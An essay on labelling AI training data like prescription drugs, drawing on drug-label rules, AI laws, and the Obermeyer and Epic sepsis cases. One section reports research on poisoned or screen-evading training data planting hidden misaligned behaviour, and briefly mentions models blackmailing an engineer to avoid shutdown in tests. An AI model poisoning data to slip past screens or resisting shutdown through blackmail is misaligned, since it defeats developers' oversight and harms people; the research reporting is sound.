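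The camps still disagree on five questions, and each matters only if the earlier ones are answered a certain way. The first is whether a description of training data tells a user something about how the system will behave, as a trial result does for a prescriber. If it doesn't, Ghassemi's "ingredients" are of no use to that user. If it does, the second question is whether professionals will read the label and change what they do, and the end of the US rule that put model cards into health-record software is not encouraging. Readers who act on a label need it to be true, so the third question is who has the access and authority to check it. The argument between labels and approval mostly depends on this question. A label that was true at launch can become false, so the fourth question is who learns about the harm and who can order a correction. All of this assumes that a government may require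 developers to publish, which is the fifth question. Musk's company xAI has raised trade-secret and free-speech objections in its lawsuit against California's training-data law.

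## What a drug-style label for training data would contain

Those questions are easier to discuss with a draft label. One way to write it is to take each heading on a drug label and ask what a developer could put there about its data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 201.57* (2017) helps because it specifies what drug companies must write under each of the seventeen headings and sometimes supplies the exact sentence.

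### The drug label, item by item

| Drug label | Closest item on a data label | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | The gravest failure that the developer can trace to the data | Weak, because developers can seldom trace a failure that far |
| 1. Indications | Intended use: the task, setting and population | Good |
| 2. Dosage | None | No counterpart |
| 3 and 16. Tablet forms, packaging | Version of the dataset and the model | Fair |
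| 4. Contraindications | Groups or settings where the developer knows the data is unfit | Fair |
| 5. Warnings | Known gaps, errors and biases | Good |
| 6. Side effects and their rates | Error rates by group | Weak, because they come from testing the model |
| 7. Drug interactions | None | No counterpart |
| 8. Use in specific populations | Subgroup coverage | Good |
| 9 and 10. Abuse, overdose | None | No counterpart |
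| 11. Description, including ingredients | Data sources, types and amounts | Good on the surface |
| 12 and 13. Action in the body, animal studies | None | No counterpart |
| 14. Trial population | The people represented in the data | Fair |
| 14. Trial results | None in the training data | No counterpart |
| 17. Advice for patients | Notice to the people the system judges | Weak |
| Revision date and recent changes | Date of the dataset and a list of changes | Good |

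Most of the empty rows describe what a drug does once someone takes it, whereas training data records what happened before anyone used the product. A developer can fill in those rows only by testing the finished model, so a label that covered only training data would leave out most of what a drug label contains.

The row on specific populations is probably the most worth copying, because it requires companies to disclose what they don't know. If a drug's trials included too few people aged 65 and over to show whether they respond differently, the company must print a set sentence saying so, or a reasonable alternative. If the trials included enough of them and found no difference, the company gives the percentages of participants who were over 65 and over 75. A company without adequate evidence in children must write that safety and effectiveness in them "have not been established". Under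 a similar rule for training data, a developer with too few images of dark skin would have to say so on the label.

*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar proposal for datasets, a 2022 format called "data cards", in which a dataset's creators report "known unknowns" such as possible shortcomings. But the creators decide which unknowns to mention, whereas the drug rule names the groups in advance. A company therefore can't overlook the elderly because nobody thought of them.

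The rule on pregnancy requires a company to give the rates of major birth defects and miscarriage among American pregnancies in general, which lets a doctor judge whether the rate with the drug is high. Data labels need similar comparisons. If women make up 34% of a dataset, they are seriously underrepresented for a tool for hiring nurses but possibly overrepresented for one for hiring roofers.

Drug law also separates missing evidence from known harm. Section 4 may list only known hazards, not theoretical ones. A data label could make the same distinction. "Few images of dark skin" would go under subgroup coverage, and "misses twice as many melanomas on dark skin" would go under warnings or contraindications once someone had measured it. Without that separation, a cautious developer could list every conceivable gap as a warning, and users would soon learn to skip the warnings.

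Some items in dataset documentation have no counterpart on a drug label. Datasheets include a question about whether the people in the data consented, and California requires developers to disclose whether the material is under copyright. No section of a drug label covers the consent of trial participants or the ownership of patents, because a prescriber doesn't need either to choose a dose. These items serve authors and the people in the data. They may be worth publishing, but the example of drug labels gives little reason to do so.

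The order of the headings matters as well. Labels in the older format begin with the description, including the ingredients, and put the indications third. A data label that began with a long list of sources would repeat the arrangement the FDA gave up in 2006.

### Ingredient, trial population or manufacturing process

The table compares data sources to ingredients, and the people in the data to the trial population. A developer could object that training data is part of the manufacturing process, which the table omits because no section of the drug label covers it. Under drug law, much of the information about ingredients and trial populations is public, while most manufacturing details are confidential, so how much a developer would disclose depends largely on which comparison is right.

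The Ambien label gives the weight of zolpidem in each tablet and names the inactive ingredients without giving their amounts. Similarly, a developer would name its main sources and give the size of the largest, but wouldn't disclose the exact mixture. This would help an author who wants to know whether a company used her books. The analogy is loose, because patients swallow a drug's ingredients, while a model's users don't receive its training data, apart from any passages the model has memorised. Nobody can predict a model's behaviour from a list of websites either, whereas chemists know what an ingredient such as lactose does in a tablet.

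The trial population is a better guide to what a hospital or an employer needs to know. Section 14 summarises the main trials, though the rule forbids "an encyclopedic listing" of every study. A developer following this pattern would summarise the age, sex and location of the people in its data, and the period the data covers. However, a drug company measures the drug's effects on the people in its trial, so a trial is closer to a model's test data than to the data the model learns from. A model trained on data from few older people may still work well for them, but only testing it on older people can show whether it does. The analogy therefore supports publishing at least as much about the test data as about the training data.

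A developer's lawyer would compare training to drug manufacturing, because the customer buys the model, and the data and training are how the company made it. Drug companies must describe their manufacturing to the regulator, and FDA guidance on applications asks for a product's composition and how the company makes it. The agency's disclosure rules then protect manufacturing methods and exact formulas. Similar rules for AI would let developers show their filtering methods and the weight they gave each source only to an inspector.

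That seems right for filtering, which takes skill and money and could be copied by a competitor, but wrong for annotation, in which people decide the correct answer for each example. The user needs to know if medical students labelled the photographs of moles, or if a "good candidate" means someone a recruiter liked in 2016, even though both facts are about how the company made the product.

Since each analogy fits part of the data, a rule could use all of them. Developers would publish the main sources, the people represented and where the right answers came from, and would send the rest to a regulator in confidence. But this depends on the regulator reading what it receives. Drug companies can keep their manufacturing methods from the public partly because the FDA sees them. If no agency inspects a developer's data, treating it like a manufacturing secret means that nobody outside the company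 sees it.

### California and the EU

California's AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, mostly follows the ingredients analogy. California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content, to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics:

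- **What the data is:** its sources or owners, how it serves the system's purpose, the number of data points, and their types.
- **Its legal status:** whether it includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information.
- **Its history:** any cleaning or processing and the reason for it, the period of collection, the dates of first use, and whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates.

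Developers may give the number of data points as a range. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must post documentation again before releasing a substantial modification. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

None of the twelve topics concerns the people the data describes. A developer could cover them all without revealing that 90% of its photographs show light skin. The law also excludes most diagnostic tools, because they don't generate content. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) describes a June 2024 version that applied to AI systems in general, so the legislature narrowed a bill that would have covered these tools. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, says the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

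The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document far more, but less of it becomes public. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven requirements that Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set for these systems. Three of them directly concern data documentation.

Article 10 regulates the data itself. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must examine the data's origin, preparation, biases and gaps, and consider the place and setting where customers will use the system. A drug-style label has no equivalent requirements, because it can accurately describe bad data.

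Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Annex IV, which uses the word "datasheets", lists the contents. The provider must describe the datasets' provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how it obtained, selected, annotated and cleaned them. Much of this corresponds to the manufacturing file for a drug. The provider keeps this documentation for the authorities, and for an outside assessor if the system needs one. Customers have no general right to see it.

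Article 13 is closer to the drug label. It requires instructions for deployers, the organisations that use the system. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the known risks. When "appropriate", they must also cover performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training and test data. That qualification gives the provider some discretion over the information an employer would most want to read. For most systems on the high-risk list, including hiring tools, the provider must also file the instructions in a public EU database, so a rejected applicant could in principle look them up.

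The rules for general-purpose models give different readers different amounts of detail. The EU's AI Office can ask for the fullest account, including the number of data points and the steps taken to detect bias. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter one, covering the type and provenance of the data and how the developer curated it. The public gets the summary that follows the Commission's template.

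In that summary, the developer groups its sources into categories such as public datasets, licensed data, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data. It gives the amount of each type of content in very broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer also lists the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, normally the top 10%. A newspaper can use this list to check whether its site was a major source, but an employer will learn almost nothing from the summary about whether the model works as well on a nurse's CV as on an engineer's.

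Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank to draw up compliance questions for a high-risk recruitment system. The system uses another company's language model, with no further training, to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. They show that if the model's developer doesn't pass on enough technical information, the employer struggles to oversee the system and applicants bear the consequences.

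### The FDA's draft for medical devices

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), asks for the most information about the people in the data, but it is still a draft. The agency issued it in January 2025, and its page is marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October 2026 that the agency had made finalising it a priority for the next twelve months. Even the final version will not bind companies, because FDA guidance consists of recommendations.

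According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Reveals AI Development Cheat Sheet in Highly Anticipated Draft Guidances* (2025), under the draft a manufacturer applying to sell a device should explain how it collected, cleaned, annotated, stored and controlled its data. It should describe how representative the data is and show that the test data is independent of the data used to build the model. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA also wants demographic characteristics for both datasets.

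Much of that information would go only to the FDA. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) reproduces a table that places the account of the development data in the application's software description, separate from the labelling. For users, the draft recommends information about the model, its proper use and its limits, written at a suitable reading level. It encourages manufacturers to put the main points on a model card. The FDA included a sample card and a sample public summary that contains one. The summary is for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

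The agency treats drugs similarly, with a large file for reviewers and a short document for users. The main difference is that a drug company must follow the label format, while a device manufacturer does not have to use the sample card.

The draft has the same gap as the European rules. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the draft doesn't directly address devices that use another company's foundation model, or the practical limits on disclosing where data came from. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, so it may still address this gap.

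### Gerke's one-page label

Gerke would require a label for every AI medical device and keep it to one page, with the details in the instructions for use. The label would have eleven headings: model identifiers, model type, model characteristics, indications for use, validation and performance, details on the datasets, preparation before use, limitations and warnings, alternative choices, privacy and security, and additional information.

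Under the dataset heading, a manufacturer would describe its training, validation and test data, including how diverse the data are and where they came from, such as health records or wearable devices. It would need a good reason for leaving out any group. A tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, for instance, can reasonably have no data from women. She also wants performance figures for every site where the manufacturer tested the device. She doesn't want labels to become an excuse for poor data, so she thinks the FDA should generally refuse to authorise a device that lacks diverse training data, even if its label discloses the problem.

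Under the heading for alternative choices, the label would name other products or treatments that the user could consider. The other schemes have no equivalent heading. Gerke expects developers to resist advertising their competitors, so she would accept a link to the FDA's website instead. For models that keep learning after sale, the manufacturer would update the label continuously and notify users, perhaps by phone or email.

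In *A Comprehensive Labeling Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)-Based Medical Devices*, Gerke (2025) prefers the design of the food panel, partly because people already know it. She notes that a few scholars have suggested drug labels but that most favour the food design. She also adds an even shorter label for the front of the package. The choice between food and drug labels matters less than it might seem, since a drug label also starts with a half-page summary, called Highlights, and puts the detail after it. Food labels lack any statement of what the product is for, and Gerke takes that from medical device labels.

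She also suggests that makers of other devices meet a test the FDA set for Apple, which had to show that people could use its heart-rhythm app correctly after reading only the labelling. The same test would be sensible for any data label, and a fifty-question datasheet would probably fail it.

| Text | Covers | Asks about the people in the data? | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI | No | The public |
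| EU AI Act, Annex IV | High-risk systems | Yes | Authorities, and an outside assessor if needed |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems | When appropriate | Customers, and the public for most listed systems |
| EU template | General-purpose models | Hardly | The public |
| FDA draft guidance | AI medical devices | Yes | The FDA, with selected facts for users |
| Gerke's proposal | AI medical devices | Yes | Users, and possibly the public |

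American rules for health-record software also required that users be given 31 facts about each predictive tool. Among the laws in the table, those that require all disclosures to be published online mainly cover data sources, while the most detailed information about people goes to officials, which is roughly the reverse of the drug label.

### A data label for a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants from their CVs. A hospital in Cork is considering it for hiring nurses, and an insurer in Dublin wants it for hiring graduate analysts. The company, the tool and all the figures are invented. The tool's label reads as follows.

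| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Ranking applicants for graduate office jobs, with a recruiter making each decision |
| Do not use for | Automatic rejection; care work or manual work |
| Sources | 240,000 applications to 38 employers, supplied under contract |
| Outside components | Another company's language model reads the CVs. No breakdown of the people in its data is available. |
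| Period | January 2016 to December 2021 |
| Places | Germany 55%, Netherlands 30%, Ireland 15% |
| What counted as a right answer | A recruiter invited the applicant to an interview |
| Sex | Men 58%, women 34%, not recorded 8% |
| Age | Over 50: 6% |
| Disability | Not recorded. Performance for disabled applicants has not been established. |
| Processing | Names, photographs and dates of birth removed before training |
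| Test on 20,000 further applications to the same employers | Of the applicants whom recruiters had invited, the tool shortlisted 81% of men, 72% of women and 64% of people over 50 (96 of 150) |
| Last updated | March 2026 |

The hospital can stop at the second line. Nursing is care work, and nothing further down would make the tool suitable.

The insurer's jobs fall within the intended use, so it has to keep reading. The number of applications probably won't affect its decision, since few employers would know what to do differently if it were 150,000. The insurer's lawyers will be interested in the contracts with the 38 employers, but those contracts don't affect who gets an interview.

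The line on right answers should concern the insurer, because the tool learned which applicants recruiters liked from data that didn't show who later did the job well. That may be acceptable if the insurer is happy with its past hiring and only wants to save time. If it hopes to find good people whom recruiters miss, it should look for another product.

The data also ends almost a year before ChatGPT came out, so the applicants in it wrote their CVs without a chatbot, while many applicants now use one. Before buying, the insurer should try the tool on last year's applications and compare its ranking with the recruiters' decisions.

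If half of the insurer's own applicants are women, the 34% in the data is a reason to worry, but only the test results show how large the problem is. Of every 100 women whom recruiters would have invited, the tool leaves 28 off the shortlist, compared with 19 of every 100 men. The insurer could have recruiters read the lower-ranked CVs as well, which would use up much of the time it hoped to save, or decline to buy the tool. The result for people over 50 looks worse but is less certain. With only 150 people in that group, the true figure could plausibly be between 56% and 72%, so the insurer might reasonably ask for a larger test first.

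Even these results depend on the recruiters' judgement. A tool that copied a biased recruiter perfectly would score 100% for both sexes, and the label would look excellent. The insurer would have to read the test results together with the line on right answers to notice this problem.

The entry on disability would also affect a careful employer. It reports no problem, but only because the figure is missing, and an insurer with legal duties to disabled applicants couldn't take that as evidence that the system works well for them. The insurer would need to run its own test or have a recruiter review those applications.

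How much of this the insurer would see depends on the law. If the tool counted as generative AI, California's rules would require the company to disclose the sources, the number of applications, the period and the processing. They should also cover the line on right answers, because the California Civil Code defines "types of data points" in labeled data as the types of labels used. They wouldn't require the figures for sex and age or the test results. In Europe, the company's technical file would probably contain nearly everything on the page, but the insurer would receive only what belonged in the instructions. Neither law would require the missing breakdown for the language model. Its developer must tell the company the type and provenance of the data, but has no duty to count how many of the people in it were women.

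## Whether training data tells users what a drug label tells prescribers

The insurer in that example needed test results as well as the lines describing the training data, whereas a doctor reading a drug label seldom has to judge a drug only by what went into it. Dataset documentation can replace test results only if knowing what went into a model is enough to predict where it will fail.

### When cost stood in for illness

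Sometimes a single fact about the training data explains a failure. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to pick out the patients likely to need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

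The researchers obtained the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. They also knew what the developer had trained the tool to predict, which outsiders seldom know. The hospital's system automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, which raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

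The tool didn't use race as an input. Its fault was that the developer had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year as a stand-in for need. Sicker people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A tool that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

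Most lines on a data label would have missed this fault. The developer could have trained on a representative sample of Americans and got the same result. Even a breakdown of accuracy by race, which model cards are supposed to include, would have looked reassuring if the developer had measured accuracy against cost. At the median score, Black and white patients went on to have similar medical costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively. The line defining a right answer would have exposed the fault, because the developer would have had to write "total medical costs in the following year" there.

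Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much the choice of target matters by training three new models on the same hospital's patients and changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. When it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up, 26.7% were. A label that described only the people in the data would have been the same for these two models.

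It's less clear that buyers would have understood the line. The use of cost was already public, since the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used tools and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that American medicine spends less on Black patients with the same needs. A buyer had to connect those two facts. A conventional test of validity wouldn't have helped, according to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, because cost would have passed as a reliable measure and the model would have been cleared. Even a buyer who saw the problem couldn't have worked out its size from the label, because that required patients' health records.

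Testing the data before anyone builds a model may be a middle way. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity and tries it on the same choice between costs and chronic conditions. With a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the method could identify the target that produced the least bias. A developer could print such a result on a data label, giving users a measurement as well as a description. But the researchers already knew the right answer in this case, so the result is weaker evidence that the method would catch an unsuspected bias.

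### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic had built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

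The usual measure of accuracy for such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

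*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, reports how the model performed on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6 or more, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of them had sepsis. Doctors who get that many false alarms may start ignoring the real ones.

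Epic disputed the choice of threshold. In a statement reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would reduce false positives. It would do so, but it wouldn't flag any of the patients the lower one missed, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

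A good data label would have given readers at least three reasons to doubt this model. One is how Epic defined sepsis. As with the cost algorithm, the most relevant line on the label would have been the one on right answers. It would have shown that Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

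The model's inputs raise another doubt. The first version of the model included antibiotics among its predictors, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. Michigan researchers later ran the model using only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model was then no more accurate than a coin toss. Much of its apparent ability to predict sepsis may have come from doctors who had already worked out what was wrong.

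The remaining doubt is whether the model will work at a given hospital. Outside tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so it performed as well as Epic had promised at some hospitals and slightly worse than chance at at least one. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This could be because such patients were scarce in the training data, or because sepsis is harder to predict in very sick people, whatever data a developer uses. A hospital would need to know the mix of patients at Epic's three sites to tell which explanation is right, and that is a decent reason to put the mix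 on the label.

All of this is easier to see in hindsight. A hospital buying the model in 2018 with a full data label would have had reasons to worry about billing codes and antibiotics, and one large reason for confidence, the 400,000 encounters. It could not have predicted from the label that the result would be 0.63 rather than 0.76, and Epic's own performance figures would have been misleading. The hospital needed a test result from someone who had applied a clinical definition of sepsis to patients Epic hadn't chosen.

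### Data that looks harmless

An expert could have found something suspicious in an honest description of the data behind the cost algorithm and the sepsis model. Two experiments from late 2026 suggest that this isn't always possible.

AI developers commonly screen training data for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether data could pass such a screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers didn't want. The researchers told a Claude model, made by Anthropic, to write such data for a small research model, and let it practise against a screen like the company's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. A label could truthfully have described that data as "fiction and dialogue, screened for harmful content".

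The experiment shows that someone can check every item in a dataset, find nothing wrong, and still be mistaken about what a model will learn from it. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident with ordinary data, because the test deliberately favoured Claude. Claude had access to the defence it was trying to beat, and screening is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a dataset's effect can also depend on what a developer mixes with it. The researchers began with 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer everything in German. The lists contained no German, but each request for a list came from a user called Michael. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from the same task, the model answered in German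 on 72% of test questions that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training longer on the original lists alone did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the original lists, so training can link German to either one, and it mostly links it to the task. The task never comes up in normal conversation, so the German doesn't either. The ordinary lists contain the same task without any link to German, so only the name predicts German. The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. The share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when a particular instruction was present, and hardly changed when it wasn't. The effect also appeared in a small program that reads handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to chatbots.

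Clarke and colleagues used small models and data they had built for the purpose, and they haven't shown the effect in a model's initial training. Still, the result is a problem for any scheme that labels datasets one at a time. A company could buy two datasets that each have an accurate label and passed testing, then combine them and get a fault that neither label mentions. Drug companies find interactions between drugs by studying them together, and a developer would likewise have to test the finished mixture.

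This research does make it look more useful to document which model produced any synthetic training data. Anthropic published an earlier experiment in which a model picked up a preference for owls from number sequences written by an owl-preferring model. The preference transferred only when both models came from the same base model. Anyone reading the sequences would have found no sign of the preference, but naming the model that wrote them would at least have given a reason to check. California's law requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model produced it.

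### Models without an indication

General-purpose models are even harder to label, starting with the indication, because they have no single intended use. The dose, trials and side-effect rates on a drug label all relate to an indication. Without one, it is hard to say even whether training data is representative. If 1% of the training text concerns medicine, that may be plenty for a travel assistant but far too little for a tool that triages emergency patients.

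The amount of data is another obstacle. A person reading 250 words a minute around the clock would need more than 50,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. Developers therefore have to describe their text by category and main source, which can leave out small quantities that matter a great deal. Clarke and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of widely different sizes, regardless of how much clean text the training data contained. A summary based on the most heavily used websites would not reveal those documents.

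Much of a chatbot's behaviour also comes from later training. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, its developer trains it on much smaller sets of examples to make it helpful and safe. Even a small set can change behaviour a lot. Researchers made a model misbehave by training it on insecure computer code, then corrected the misbehaviour with about 200 harmless examples.

The order of training also matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models that became misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Further training on good examples reduced misaligned answers to a low rate in most cases, whether or not the good examples covered the same subject as the bad ones. Two models trained on the same bad data can therefore behave quite differently, depending on the training that followed. The data used last may be more informative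 than the largest dataset, which an ingredients list would put first.

Even developers, who have all the training data, have trouble tracing a model's behaviour to it. In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic saw similar behaviour in its Claude 4 models and concluded that its safety training needed to improve, but its researchers didn't know at first what was causing the behaviour. If developers can't find the cause with the full data, a hospital has little chance of finding it with a two-page summary.

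### Labelling the deployment instead

Organisations use general-purpose models for specific tasks, though. A hospital might use one to summarise discharge notes, and a bank might use one to score job applicants. A label could cover the particular use instead of the underlying model. Nsoesie and Ghassemi's label, with its approved and unapproved uses, more or less takes this use-by-use approach, as does the EU's list of high-risk uses. The deployed tool has an indication and a population, and its errors are measurable.

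This is a good answer for the performance section, because a bank can find out whether its tool rejects too many qualified women without reading any of the text that trained the language model. It's a much weaker answer for the data section. A bank that uses another company's model unchanged, like the one Punzi and colleagues worked with, has no training data of its own to describe. A bank that trains the model further could describe only the last few thousand examples, which it used for that training.

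Further training can also affect more than the intended use. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, models trained on bad examples from a narrow domain gave misaligned answers to general questions, and some kinds of question produced far more of these answers than others. A tool that only returns a score may be safe from this, because users can't ask it anything else. But if nurses can type any request into a note-summarising tool, somebody needs to test it on requests outside the use on its label.

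Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, is a practical test of labelling by deployment, although it's a narrow tool rather than a chatbot. Epic replaced the billing-code definition of sepsis with a clinical one, and hospitals can tune the model on their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as locally trained, so no single data label from Epic could describe every copy. Each hospital would need its own label, and the population line would be nearly ideal because it would name that hospital's patients.

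Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it in this way. It performed better than the old version at every site, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This supports the view that inputs matter, since Epic had fixed much of what critics of the old data would have objected to. But Epic had also changed the type of model, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

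The results still varied between sites in ways that matter for patient care. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert score of 14 and another needed 37. At those settings, 26% of flagged patients had sepsis at the best site, compared with 13% at the worst. The typical warning came about ten hours before sepsis at one site and less than two hours before it at another. A label disclosing only that the hospital had tuned the model on its own patients would have been accurate at all four sites but would have shown none of these differences.

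### What a data label needs beside it

To serve the same purpose as a drug label, a data label needs test results next to it, and the cases above show fairly specifically which ones. The test has to measure the outcome the user cares about, which may not be the one the developer trained the model to predict. Testing the cost algorithm against costs revealed almost nothing wrong with it. The results should be broken down by group, with the number of people in each, and at least some should come from places that supplied none of the training data. Someone other than the developer should choose the definitions. Epic's claim and Michigan's finding differed partly because Epic and Michigan defined sepsis differently.

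A user may also need to test a model locally, as Wong and colleagues recommend for any hospital that installs the new sepsis model. This is a large demand because sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of the encounters they studied. At that rate, a hospital would need about 3,000 encounters to see 100 cases, and even then it couldn't learn much about small groups of patients. Large academic hospitals can manage that, but a small one would probably have to share results with similar hospitals. By contrast, a family doctor isn't expected to repeat the trials in section 14 of the label before prescribing a sleeping pill.

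The data lines are still useful, mainly because they help people decide what to test. "Total medical costs" on a label is a reason to check the tool against patients' actual health. "Billing codes" is a reason to check it against a clinical definition, and a dataset that ends in 2015 is a reason to try last year's patients. After a failure, the same lines help explain it and give the developer some idea of what to fix.

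The label would also need to give the model version for each set of results, since a developer can retrain a model or change the underlying one. If nobody has tested the current version on a group or for a use, the label should state that. For a general-purpose model sold without any stated use, such statements would fill most of the performance section until a hospital or an employer picked a task and tested the model on it.

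## Whether professionals read labels and act on them

A line such as "billing codes" helps a hospital decide what to test only if somebody at the hospital reads it. Researchers have far more evidence on this for drugs than for AI, because they can compare prescriptions before and after the FDA changes a label. Prescription records show what doctors did, but not whether they read the label. A doctor may have heard about a new warning from a newspaper, a colleague or a letter from the manufacturer.

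### What boxed warnings change

*Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues, 2012) reviews research published between 1990 and 2010 on label changes, boxed warnings and public advisories. About a third of the 49 articles included concerned antidepressants. Some FDA messages had a strong, immediate effect, but many had a delayed effect or none. Warnings about a specific drug tended to reduce its use sharply. When the FDA asked for closer monitoring, doctors often prescribed the drug less, but they monitored patients only slightly more, and only for a short time. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescribing to other groups too.

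The boxed warning on newer antipsychotics is one of the clearer successes. In April 2005 the FDA announced that these drugs raised the death rate in elderly patients with dementia, from about 2.6% on placebo to 4.5% over a typical ten-week trial, and required the warning. *Impact of FDA Black Box Advisory on Antipsychotic Medication Use* (Ray Dorsey and colleagues, 2010) tracked the drugs' use through a national survey of doctors. Use in patients with dementia had been growing by 16% a year and fell by 19% in the year after the warning. Use in all patients had been growing by 34% a year and fell by 2%, so the warning probably discouraged doctors from prescribing to some patients it didn't cover.

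Cisapride, a heartburn drug that could cause fatal heart rhythms, is the standard example of a label warning that failed. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning, and doctors received letters about the change. Walter Smalley and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, measured the share of users at three sites who had an illness or took another medicine that ruled the drug out. That share fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third. The manufacturer withdrew cisapride from general sale in 2000.

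The difference may come from how much work each warning required of doctors. A doctor prescribing an antipsychotic to someone with dementia already had the diagnosis in mind, while a doctor treating heartburn had to check a list of heart conditions and other medicines, some of which another doctor might have prescribed.

Anita Wagner and colleagues (2006) found a similar pattern in *FDA Drug Prescribing Warnings*, a study of about 930,000 members of ten health plans. Doctors hardly ever prescribed the drugs in the study alongside medicines that the boxed warnings ruled out, and they seldom gave pregnant women drugs that were strictly forbidden in pregnancy. But when a warning called for a laboratory test before treatment, they started 49.6% of treatments without one.

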